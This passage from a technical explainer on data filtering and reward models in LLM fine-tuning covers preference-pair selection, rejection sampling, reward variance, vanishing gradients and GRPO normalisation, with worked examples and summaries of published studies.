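| Drop prompts | None | Drop prompts with low scores or wide gaps |

### Ranks and thresholds

In the four-answer example, keeping the top half selects answers 1 and 2 with either judge. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the same two answers with judge B but none with judge A, whose highest score is 0.54. Dropping pairs with a score gap below 0.3 removes all six of judge A's pairs, although all six are labeled correctly. It removes two of judge B's pairs, including the only one that judge B labels incorrectly.

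Real reward models also differ in how widely they spread their scores. *RS-DPO* (2024) builds DPO pairs from sampled answers whose scores differ by more than a threshold. It reports that the scores of weaker reward models often bunch around the mean, so a threshold chosen for one reward model may keep too few pairs with another.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of each grader's own scores solves this problem, but it doesn't make scores on different prompts comparable. Suppose a developer keeps the top quarter of all answers, and 74% of the variance in scores lies between prompts, as it did for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge. If the scores are normally distributed, the filter keeps 9% of the answers to an average prompt. It keeps 64% if the prompt's average score is one standard deviation above the mean for all prompts, and 0.1% if it is one standard deviation below. If easy prompts have the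 higher averages, the filter mostly keeps answers to easy prompts.

A fixed threshold only works if scores are comparable across prompts, but comparable scores don't stop it from removing answers to hard prompts. If those answers really are worse, a threshold on perfectly accurate scores will drop them, even when they are the best available.

Score levels can also depend on how well the user wrote the prompt. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored the preferred answers in five public DPO datasets with one reward model. In most of the datasets, better-written prompts had higher-scoring answers, so a score threshold would favour those prompts.

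### Keeping good answers for fine-tuning

In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the policy samples several answers to each prompt, the developer discards those that fail a check, and the policy trains on the rest. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of this as a baseline. The model answers each question five times, and one of its correct answers, picked at random, becomes the training example. Questions it never answers correctly are left out of that round. The model trains on the chosen answers for one epoch, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times, stopping early if validation accuracy hasn't improved for five rounds.

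That recipe checks answers for correctness. If a reward model or judge does the checking, some bad answers get through. Let g be the share of sampled answers that are good, t the share of good answers that pass, and f the share of bad answers that pass. The share of good answers in the kept set, its *precision*, is

precision = g · t / [g · t + (1 − g) · f].

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are good. A lenient checker that passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones keeps 180 good and 80 bad, so 69% of the kept answers are good. A strict checker that passes 50% of good answers and 1% of bad ones keeps 100 good and 8 bad, so 93% are good, but it keeps only 10.8% of the data instead of 26%. The table shows the same calculation for easier and harder prompts.

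| Good answers before filtering | Lenient: kept | Lenient: good | Strict: kept | Strict: good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 97% | 40% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 10.8% | 93% |
| 2% | 12% | 16% | 2% | 51% |

Filtering multiplies the ratio of good to bad answers by t/f, where t is the fraction of good answers the checker passes and f is the fraction of bad answers it passes. This factor is 9 for the lenient checker and 50 for the strict one. The strict checker produces the cleaner data because it passes so few bad answers, even though it rejects half of the good ones.

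When a checker rejects good answers, the developer can often make up for it by sampling more. Collecting 100 good answers from the 20% row takes 1,000 samples with the strict checker and about 560 with the lenient one. False passes do more harm, because supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(y | x) over the kept answers and usually gives them all the same weight, so the policy learns to imitate bad answers as faithfully as good ones. A policy that imitated the kept set perfectly would answer well 69% of the time with the lenient checker and 93% with the strict one.

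Repeating the process helps only if the checker's errors vary. With random errors, a second round of lenient filtering would raise the share of good answers from 69% to 95%. But if the checker always passes the same bad answers, the second round changes nothing, because every answer the policy now gives has already passed.

Rejecting correct answers does more harm when they are rare. If a policy solves a question 20% of the time, five samples include a correct answer with probability 67%. At a success rate of 2%, that probability is only 10%, and a checker that rejects half of the correct answers lowers the chance of keeping one to 5%. Several rounds of sampling help. Even if the policy never improved, 15 rounds of five samples would produce a correct answer to the harder question 78% of the time. But with an imperfect checker, the answers it accepts on hard prompts are also the least reliable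 (last row of the table).

Sampling more answers can't restore a kind of answer that the checker consistently rejects. Suppose 10% of correct solutions use an unusual method, and the checker passes 5% of those and 55% of the standard ones. It still passes half of all correct solutions, but the unusual method's share falls from 10% to 1%. Picking at random among the correct answers, as in *Beyond Reasoning*, leaves the mix of methods roughly as the policy produced it. Picking the highest-scored answer would shift the mix towards whatever style the grader scores highest.

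### Dropping doubtful pairs

The simplest filter for preference pairs drops those on which a reward model disagrees with the label. It needs only the reward model's ranking of two answers to the same prompt. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, their reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, so this filter also removes some correctly labeled pairs.

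A correctly labeled preference pair can still be harmful if both answers are poor, because the quality of the preferred answer usually matters more in DPO than that of the rejected one. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto et al., 2024) therefore drops pairs whose preferred answer is worse than what the policy can already generate. Before each pass through the data, the policy generates a new answer to every prompt. If a reward model scores the new answer above the preferred one, the method permanently removes the pair from the training set.

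This rule gets stricter as the policy improves, and it doesn't need scores to be comparable across prompts. If the reward model ranks perfectly and the policy stays the same, a preferred answer at quantile F passes all m checks with probability Fᵐ. The quantile of the best of n samples has density n Fⁿ⁻¹, so on average a fraction n/(n + m) of such answers pass. After five checks, 29% of the pairs remain if the preferred answer was the better of two samples, and 76% if it was the best of 16.

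Morimura and colleagues tested filtered DPO on this kind of mixture. For half of the prompts, the preferred answer was the better of two samples, and for the other half it was the best of 16. A separate reward model chose the preferred answers and served as the measure of true quality, so the labels were right by that measure and only the quality of the answers varied. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on the mixture did about as well as ordinary DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone.

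In a more realistic test, a quarter of the answers came from Anthropic's dialogue datasets and the policy's starting version wrote the rest. Filtering raised the trained policy's win rate against that starting version, as judged by GPT-4o, from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness. The policies in these tests had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger policies.

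Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, filter by the size of the gap instead, because labelling errors tend to cluster on close pairs. They measure each gap twice, once with a Skywork reward model and once with the implicit reward of a small model that they first train with DPO on 2,000 pairs. The two gaps correlate only weakly. The method turns each gap into a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, treats it as the probability that the label is right, and combines the numbers as

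P = ∏pᵢ / [∏pᵢ + ∏(1 − pᵢ)].

Two values of 0.9 give a P of 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top. The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors. The method keeps the pairs with the highest P in the whole dataset, so it also assumes that a gap of a given size means about the same on every prompt.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways and measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

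| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward-model gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Gaps near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative gaps | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the reward model scored the rejected response far above the chosen one, was harmful in all three datasets. Pairs with gaps near zero were also worse than random ones, but by much less. On dialogue, the pairs with the largest reward-model gaps were no better than random ones, even though Skywork ranked highly on RewardBench. Deng and colleagues suggest that this kind of preference was unlike those in Skywork's training data. The comparison with the whole dataset is harder to interpret because every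 run made two passes through its data, so the full set gave the policy many more updates.

### Dropping whole prompts

A vague or incoherent prompt can spoil every preference pair built from it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, look for such prompts by examining their answers, because they expect a bad prompt to produce poor answers that differ widely in quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and a reward model scored the answers to pick the best and worst for each prompt. The filter, called RIP, kept a prompt only if the score and length of its worst answer were above the median for all prompts and the score gap between its best and worst answers was below the median. This left 4,538 prompts.

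DPO on the filtered prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for DPO on all 20,000. With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the filter raised the win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%. Filtering by a much larger language model's direct ratings of the prompts was no better than not filtering on this benchmark, though it helped a little on two others.

Median thresholds adapt to the reward model's scale, but the first condition still needs scores that are comparable across prompts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reuses the filter with fixed thresholds, including a minimum score of −1 for the rejected answer and a maximum gap of 1. These would need to be reset for a different reward model.

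RIP also removed nearly all the unsafe prompts. Filtering on the score of the rejected answer alone reduced their share of the data from 12.3% to 0.04%. Yu and colleagues present this as an advantage, and explain that rejected answers to unsafe prompts tend to be short and low-scoring. But a short refusal may be the right answer to a harmful request, and the filtered data contain almost no examples that could teach a policy when to refuse. The researchers leave safety evaluations to future work. The limit on gaps also removed many coding and technical questions, which they say are not necessarily bad prompts.

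The same loss can occur when a valuable prompt has a wrong label. *ROPO* gives the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which a noise filter might drop because its answer pair is mislabelled. *ROPO* samples new answers so that the prompt can stay in the data.

Djuhera and colleagues tried to repair this kind of loss. They first built a mixture of 170,000 pairs from the five datasets, keeping well-written prompts, pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label, and preferred answers with high enough scores. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained on the mixture matched one trained on TuluDPO, the best single dataset, on average (54.2 against 54.0 over 14 benchmarks), but did worse on code, instruction following and competition maths. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the mixture, against 48.6% of TuluDPO when counted the same way, and the share of reasoning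 requests fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. The filter only partly explains these shifts, since the mixture also drew on datasets with more maths and code.

Adding 17,000 maths and code pairs then raised the average to 55.4, and adding 3,000 information and reasoning pairs from less well-written prompts raised it to 56.0. The last addition improved all eight policies tested, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. So it can be worth keeping a small number of examples that a quality filter would exclude, although gains this small could be partly due to chance.

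Removing hard prompts can still help DPO. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) dropped the hardest 70% of prompts when training Tulu 3 8B SFT on its own answers. With one reward model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 39.5%, compared with 36.4% with all the prompts and 35.1% with a random subset. A second reward model gave similar results. But AlpacaEval covers general requests, so it may not detect a loss of skill on hard problems.

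Developers who prepare prompts for online RL often keep the hard ones. In *LORE* (2025), a system that rates search results for relevance, the starting model answered each prompt eight times. The developers dropped prompts with eight correct answers, kept only some of those with five to seven, and kept all those with four or fewer. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that it is also common to remove the hardest prompts before training on reasoning tasks. These filters count correct answers, so a given threshold corresponds to the same success rate on every prompt.

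### The dispute over small gaps

Deng and colleagues keep pairs with a large gap between the two answers' scores, while Yu and colleagues prefer a small gap. They disagree partly because the gap doesn't always measure the same thing. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, every pair consists of the best and worst of 64 answers, so the gap measures how widely the scores spread on that prompt. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap averages about 4.7 standard deviations. Even a pair with a small gap contains the extremes of the pool. In UltraFeedback, the answers come from various models, and a small gap may mean the two answers are nearly tied.

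This doesn't settle the matter, because Deng and colleagues also tested pairs made from the best and worst of five answers by one model. With Llama-3 8B Instruct, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps gave a win rate of 35.1%, against 31.5% for random pairs. Choosing pairs with similar texts, which doesn't require a reward model, gave almost the same win rate, 35.0%. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, similar texts did better than large gaps (28.2% against 26.3%). Pairs with similar texts can therefore be useful, at least for training a policy that already follows instructions well.

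The evidence for preferring small gaps is also less direct than it seems, because RIP's main results combine three conditions, and the gap was the least effective of them at finding bad prompts. Filtering on the gap alone reduced the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 17.7%, while filtering on the rejected answer's score reduced it to 10.4%. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) even favours prompts on which preferences between answers vary most. Training on these prompts beat training on those with the largest reward gaps, especially when a weak one-billion-parameter reward model selected them. The paper's prompts came from existing preference datasets, where a wide spread may be less likely to indicate an incoherent request than in raw user conversations.

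Other work supports using large-gap pairs for plain DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained on 5,000 pairs from each level of difficulty and found that the easy, large-gap pairs gave faster learning and higher win rates. It suggests training on these pairs first. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed a perfect reward model to separate difficulty from labelling errors. Large-gap pairs still did better, particularly with small models, and training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

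Wrong labels therefore can't be the whole reason small-gap pairs do worse. A correct label on two nearly equal answers still gives the policy little to learn. A large gap can also be meaningless, since a reward model may score one of two equally valid answers much higher. Malik and colleagues test for this by checking whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A developer who filters by gap needs a grader that passes this test and also ranks the answers correctly.

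## Why can an accurate judge give a weak signal in online RL?

In online RL, the size of each update depends on how far apart the judge scores the policy's answers. A judge that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score therefore changes the policy very slowly.

### How scores become updates

The mathematics is simplest for a policy that has one adjustable number, θ_y, for each possible answer y to a prompt. The *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

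π(y) = exp θ_y / Σ_z exp θ_z.

Training tries to raise the expected score, V = Σ_y π(y) r(y). A small increase in θ_y raises the probability of answer y at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other answer z at the rate π(y)π(z). Adding up the effects on V gives

∂V/∂θ_y = π(y) r(y) − π(y) Σ_z π(z) r(z) = π(y) · [r(y) − V].

The term in brackets is the advantage. Each step of *policy gradient* training moves the numbers in the direction of these derivatives, so it pushes each answer by its probability times its advantage. The push is small for an answer that the policy rarely gives, even an excellent one, and for a common answer whose score is close to the average. If a judge's scores were 100 times closer together, every push would be 100 times smaller, even though the judge would still rank the answers in the same order.

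In a real language model, the same parameters affect the probabilities of all answers. The update averages A(y) · ∇ log π(y) over sampled answers, where A(y) is the advantage. The advantage still scales each answer's contribution, and its sign sets the direction.

### The two example judges

In the four-answer example, the policy gives each answer with probability 1/4. Judge A's scores average 0.525 and judge B's average 0.5, which leads to these pushes:

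| Answer | True quality | Push from judge A | Push from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.00375 | +0.075 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.00125 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.00125 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.00375 | −0.125 |

The same derivation shows how these pushes affect true quality. A small increase in θ_y raises the policy's average true quality by π(y) times the answer's true advantage, which is its true quality minus the average. Multiplying this by the push and adding up over the answers gives the initial rate of gain:

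Σ_y π(y)² · A_true(y) · A_judge(y).

The rate is 0.0011 with judge A and 0.040 with judge B. The policy therefore improves about 36 times faster at first with judge B, even though judge B ranks the answers less accurately. A judge whose scores equalled true quality would give a rate of 0.0425, so judge B's swap of the two best answers lowers the initial rate by only 6%.

If a training run had only one prompt, a developer could make up for judge A's small gaps by raising the learning rate 36-fold. But a run uses the same learning rate for all its prompts, and a rate that suits those with tiny gaps would be far too high for the others.

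A KL penalty makes small gaps even more harmful because it limits which policies training can reach. With a coefficient β of 0.05, the formula for the best attainable policy gives an average true quality of 0.59 under judge A and 0.80 under judge B, up from 0.5 at the start.

### Reward variance

The usual measure of these gaps is the reward variance, the average squared advantage over the policy's answers to a prompt:

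Var = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − V]² = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²].

In the second form, y and y′ are two answers sampled independently from the policy. Expanding the square gives E[(r(y) − r(y′))²] = 2E[r(y)²] − 2V², so the two forms are equal. Reward variance is therefore half the mean squared difference between the rewards of two sampled answers. The variance is 0.000125 for judge A and 0.17 for judge B.

If the policy gives N answers equally often, the initial rate of gain in true quality equals

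ρ · σ_true · σ_judge / N,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and each σ is a standard deviation, the square root of a variance. Judge A has the slightly higher correlation, 0.98 against 0.94. But its standard deviation is 0.011, compared with 0.41 for judge B, and this difference matters far more.

*Variance* has other meanings in this field. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use it for the random error in gradient estimates, which they try to reduce. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses it for uncertainty about a single answer's score, and finds that subtracting a penalty for this uncertainty makes the choice among answers more reliable.

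### Which answers supply the signal

Online RL also learns from answers that reranking almost never returns. Suppose the scores are evenly spread and the policy gives all its answers equally often. Each answer then contributes to the rise in the expected score in proportion to its squared advantage. The top and bottom tenths of answers each account for 24% of the rise, while the middle fifth accounts for less than 1%.

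Best-of-16 reranking mostly picks answers that the judge scores in the top tenth. In online RL, half of the signal comes from answers in the bottom half, which training makes less likely. A reranking test therefore barely checks the judge's scores for many of the answers that training uses.

### The vanishing gradient

The connection between reward variance and slow training comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They prove that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward for a prompt satisfies

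‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · σ^(2/3).

Here L is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, J measures how strongly the parameters can affect the network's outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so training can stall on a prompt where the policy's answers are all equally mediocre. The researchers prove a similar result for PPO.

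They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a reward variance near zero and a low average reward. One was NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage. Before training, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs got the same low reward.

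PPO reached an average training reward of only 0.10 on NarrativeQA. Raising the learning rate lowered the result to 0.05 or less. Sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for varied outputs didn't help either. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales the gradient for a whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute hardly anything compared with the rest. Training the model on example answers before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. When this initial training used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, the later RL run still achieved 96% of the reward it reached after the full initial training.

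PPO could also have failed because the policy hardly ever sampled a good answer, which would make its gradient estimates poor. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the gradient exactly. They trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1. RL quickly raised the rewarded label's probability if the model had already learned to give that label. Otherwise, almost all the probability lay on labels with the same reward of −1, and RL made little progress in a reasonable time. Supervised training on the rewarded label succeeded in both cases.

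These models were small, and none of the rewards came from human preferences. The study therefore left open how much reward variance matters when the reward model is imperfect.

### Perfect rankings and slow learning

Razin and colleagues took up that question in 2025. Their first theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, whether that reward is the judge's score or true quality. For a language model, the time is at least proportional to

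(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average covers the training prompts and the variance is the one at the start of training. A reward variance 1,000 times smaller thus raises the minimum time tenfold.

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. But when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are provably small too, so the policy's parameters can't move far in a short time. The constant in this bound depends on how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs, so a sharp rise in that sensitivity during training could offset some of the delay.

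A stronger bound, with an exponent of −1/2, holds for policies with one number per answer. Judge B's reward variance is 1,360 times judge A's, and the square root of 1,360 is about 37, close to the 36-fold difference in their initial rates. Under both bounds, low variance guarantees slow progress, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress in true quality.

The second theorem shows that for any starting policy with one number per answer, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise true quality by a given amount, and a very inaccurate one with which it is quick. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them scores within a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. It orders a pair correctly only if the pair includes the good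 answer, so with 1,000 possible answers its pairwise accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/π₀(y*), where π₀(y*) is the starting policy's probability of giving the good answer.

The inaccurate reward model can still train a model quickly because it is right about the one answer that training needs. Its many mistakes involve answers with low scores, which training makes less likely anyway. The researchers also prove, more generally, that reward models at almost any level of accuracy can make training either slow or fast. They don't suggest that accurate reward models tend to be worse, and accuracy still protects against reward hacking later in training.

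All these proofs assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, so the theory needs an experimental test.

### The Pythia experiment

For their main test, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on example answers to get the starting policy. They used scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a proxy for true quality. They relabelled UltraFeedback's preference pairs with ArmoRM, then used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the other 8,284 for RL.

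The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The first was trained only on pairs of the starting policy's own answers. For the others, the policy's answers supplied the pairs for 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, and UltraFeedback supplied the rest. The researchers made a sixth reward model, which was perfectly accurate but had low variance, by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

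| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before training, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so each reward variance in the table is also the share of variation that lies within prompts. For ArmoRM, that share is about a quarter. The rest is differences between prompts, which cancel out of the advantage. A reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own answers has much more of its variation within prompts, where online RL can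 use it.

The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, set the KL coefficient to 0.05 and ran each experiment three times.

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. The more accurate models also usually let the policy reach a given level of true quality while staying closer to its starting point.

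The sixth reward model gives almost no signal on half of the prompts, but on the other half its gaps are as clear as ArmoRM's. Judge A, by contrast, has tiny gaps everywhere. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor wouldn't have worked, because dividing by the standard deviation would have undone the change. The paper reports similar results for other shares of prompts and other scaling factors.

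To see which property best predicted early progress, the researchers correlated each one with the gain in true quality after one epoch. They also repeated several variations of the test with the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
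| Pythia-1B, different measure of true quality | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, prepared on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

The combined measure averages the accuracies on the two kinds of answers, then averages the result with the reward variance. In the main experiment, it predicted the gain better than accuracy or variance alone. But the theory doesn't justify using a simple average. The correlations also come from only six reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.834 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the sixth model, which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance.

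In the Pythia-1B experiments, reward variance was a much weaker predictor of true quality. It better predicted the gain in the reward model's own score, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98 across the four experiments. This fits the theory, since variance helps training raise whatever the reward model measures. In the last experiment in the table, five of the six reward models had nearly the same variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, so a correlation with variance would be hard to detect.

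The correlations reflect early training on about half of the prompts, because a full pass through the prompts took two epochs in this setup. True quality here is also the score from another reward model, ArmoRM, and a policy could raise that score without writing answers that people prefer.

### Why variance depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge, because it is calculated over the answers that the policy gives. If a policy learns to avoid answers 3 and 4 in the example and gives the other two equally often, the reward variance under judge B falls from 0.17 to 0.01. Judge B's scores haven't changed, but the two answers that the policy still gives have similar scores, and the worse answer scores higher.

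With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that passes with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes how prompts move during training from unsolved, through a middle stage with high variance, to solved. It proposes sampling more answers to prompts whose variance is high under the current policy. The method is also more likely to keep prompts with rare successes than prompts with rare failures, even when their variance is the same. The first kind is about to become informative, while the second has already been through the high-variance stage.

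Razin and colleagues' third theorem shows that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose y and y′ are both good answers. One reward model gives 1 to y and −1 to everything else, while another gives 1 to y′ and −1 to everything else. A policy that often produces y but hardly ever produces y′ learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. A policy that often produces y′ but hardly ever produces y learns faster from the second. This holds even if both policies start with the same average true quality.

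To test this, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true quality for three of the policies, with the reward variance in brackets. The researchers had already fine-tuned the first two on UltraFeedback answers, and the third was the public instruction-tuned version of Llama.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
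|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 (0.41) | 0.280 (0.50) | 0.105 (0.26) |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 (0.53) | 0.278 (0.56) | 0.124 (0.32) |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 (0.54) | 0.320 (0.60) | 0.097 (0.30) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 (0.55) | 0.274 (0.64) | 0.101 (0.34) |

A different reward model ranked first for each policy, though only by a tiny margin for Pythia. Every reward model also had much lower variance on the instruction-tuned policy than on the other Llama policy.

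Other runs give weaker evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy. With GRPO instead of RLOO, the four reward models' results for the second policy ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, too close to separate. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain on all three larger policies, which have about three billion parameters each. The theorem shows that the best reward model can change with the policy, but in practice one reward model may be best for many policies.

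A mismatch like this might also partly explain why Llama-based reward models trained Tulu policies badly in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

### Variance without information

High reward variance helps only if the differences in reward between answers follow true quality. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies in the table, and its score rose more in training than that of any other reward model. But it ordered only 64–68% of the policies' answer pairs correctly, compared with 70–76% for the others. Training Pythia-1B with RM-Gemma-2B raised the reward model's score by 0.474 but true quality by only 0.108. Training it with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised that reward model's score by 0.322 and true quality by 0.176.

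Under the formula for the initial rate of gain, random errors in a judge's scores can raise the reward variance without raising the average rate of gain. Suppose a flaw in judge A adds a random error to each answer's score, unrelated to quality and with a standard deviation of 0.4. The reward variance rises from 0.000125 to about 0.12 on average, almost as high as judge B's. The average rate of gain stays at 0.0011 because the errors are as likely to favour bad answers as good ones. But any particular set of errors now affects the updates far more than the judge's correct ordering does. If the errors are normally distributed, the first updates lower true quality about 48% of the time.

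Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't add information. Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates, and in their preliminary experiments it didn't change the overall pattern. They leave open how best to train reward models that separate a policy's answers more widely. They suggest encouraging a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers during training, or combining several reward models, since one may separate answers that another scores almost equally.

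## Does normalising rewards solve the problem of low variance?

Normalising rewards isn't enough to solve the problem of low variance. If it were, accuracy would be the property that matters after all. The units of a reward are arbitrary, so multiplying judge A's scores by 37 gives them the same spread as judge B's without changing the order of any answers, and many RL algorithms rescale rewards automatically. But rescaling enlarges a judge's errors as much as its correct distinctions, and it can't separate answers with tied scores.

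### Global scaling and group scaling

*Global scaling* divides all of a judge's scores by one constant, such as their standard deviation over a sample of prompts and answers. This puts different judges on a common scale, but if the gaps between answers' scores are unusually small on one prompt, they stay small relative to those on other prompts. Differences in average score between prompts also make the constant larger. If 74% of the variance lies between prompts, as it did for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, the typical standard deviation within a prompt is only about 0.5 after scaling.

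*Group scaling* treats each prompt separately. In GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines it, the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Multiplying all the scores in a group by the same positive number doesn't change these advantages. Judge A's tiny score gaps therefore produce updates as large as judge B's.

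### The two example judges after normalisation

If a group contains each of the four example answers once, GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.34 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.45 | +1.21 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −1.34 | −1.21 |

Without normalisation, the initial rate of gain in true quality was ρ · σ_true · σ_judge / N. Dividing the rewards by the judge's standard deviation leaves ρ · σ_true / N, so the judges now differ only in their correlation ρ. The ratio of their rates becomes 1.61 to 1.55, which means judge A, with its better ordering, initially improves true quality slightly faster. Normalising therefore does solve the problem of low variance for a judge whose small gaps are exact.

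But real judges' scores vary between calls. Suppose every score contains a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two points on a 100-point scale. The error adds 0.0004 to the variance of judge A's scores, which was only 0.000125. Only 24% of the variance is now signal, and the correlation with true quality falls from 0.98 to about 0.48, while judge B's correlation stays at 0.94.

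| Initial rate of gain | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 0.0011 | 0.040 |
| With normalisation | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| With normalisation and scoring noise | about 0.049 | about 0.097 |

The ratio of signal to noise among the answers to one prompt is what matters after normalisation, and rescaling cannot change it. Averaging repeated scores raises the ratio, but judge A would need about 40 calls per answer to match a single call to judge B.

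An accuracy test can detect the problem if it uses single noisy scores, as training does. Judge A's expected pairwise accuracy would fall from 100% to 72%, while judge B's would stay at 83%. Testing judge A on scores averaged over many calls would hide this drop.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often such noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. In a group of G answers, after the average is subtracted but before the division, each advantage has an error with standard deviation σ_noise · √(1 − 1/G). With judge A, answer 2 should get a positive advantage, but the noise makes it negative in 39% of groups. The paper summarises a judge by the probability that an answer one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the correct sign, and notes that this is optimistic because most answers are closer to the mean.

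### What the variance experiments leave open

Razin and colleagues scaled their reward models globally, so differences in raw units can't explain their results. In a further experiment with Pythia-1B, they divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, which gave all six the same average variance at the start. The correlation between the original variances and the gain in true quality then fell from 0.409 to 0.279, while the correlation for accuracy on the policy's own answers rose from 0.290 to 0.416. Both changes are in the direction the objection predicts, but with six reward models they could easily be chance.

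The researchers conclude that variance and progress are still linked under this scaling. The link is clear for the gain in the reward model's own score, where the correlation was 0.936, but not for the gain in true quality. Variance can also still differ between prompts when the averages are equal. The perfectly accurate reward model still had almost no variance on half of the prompts, so its variance on the other half was about twice the average.

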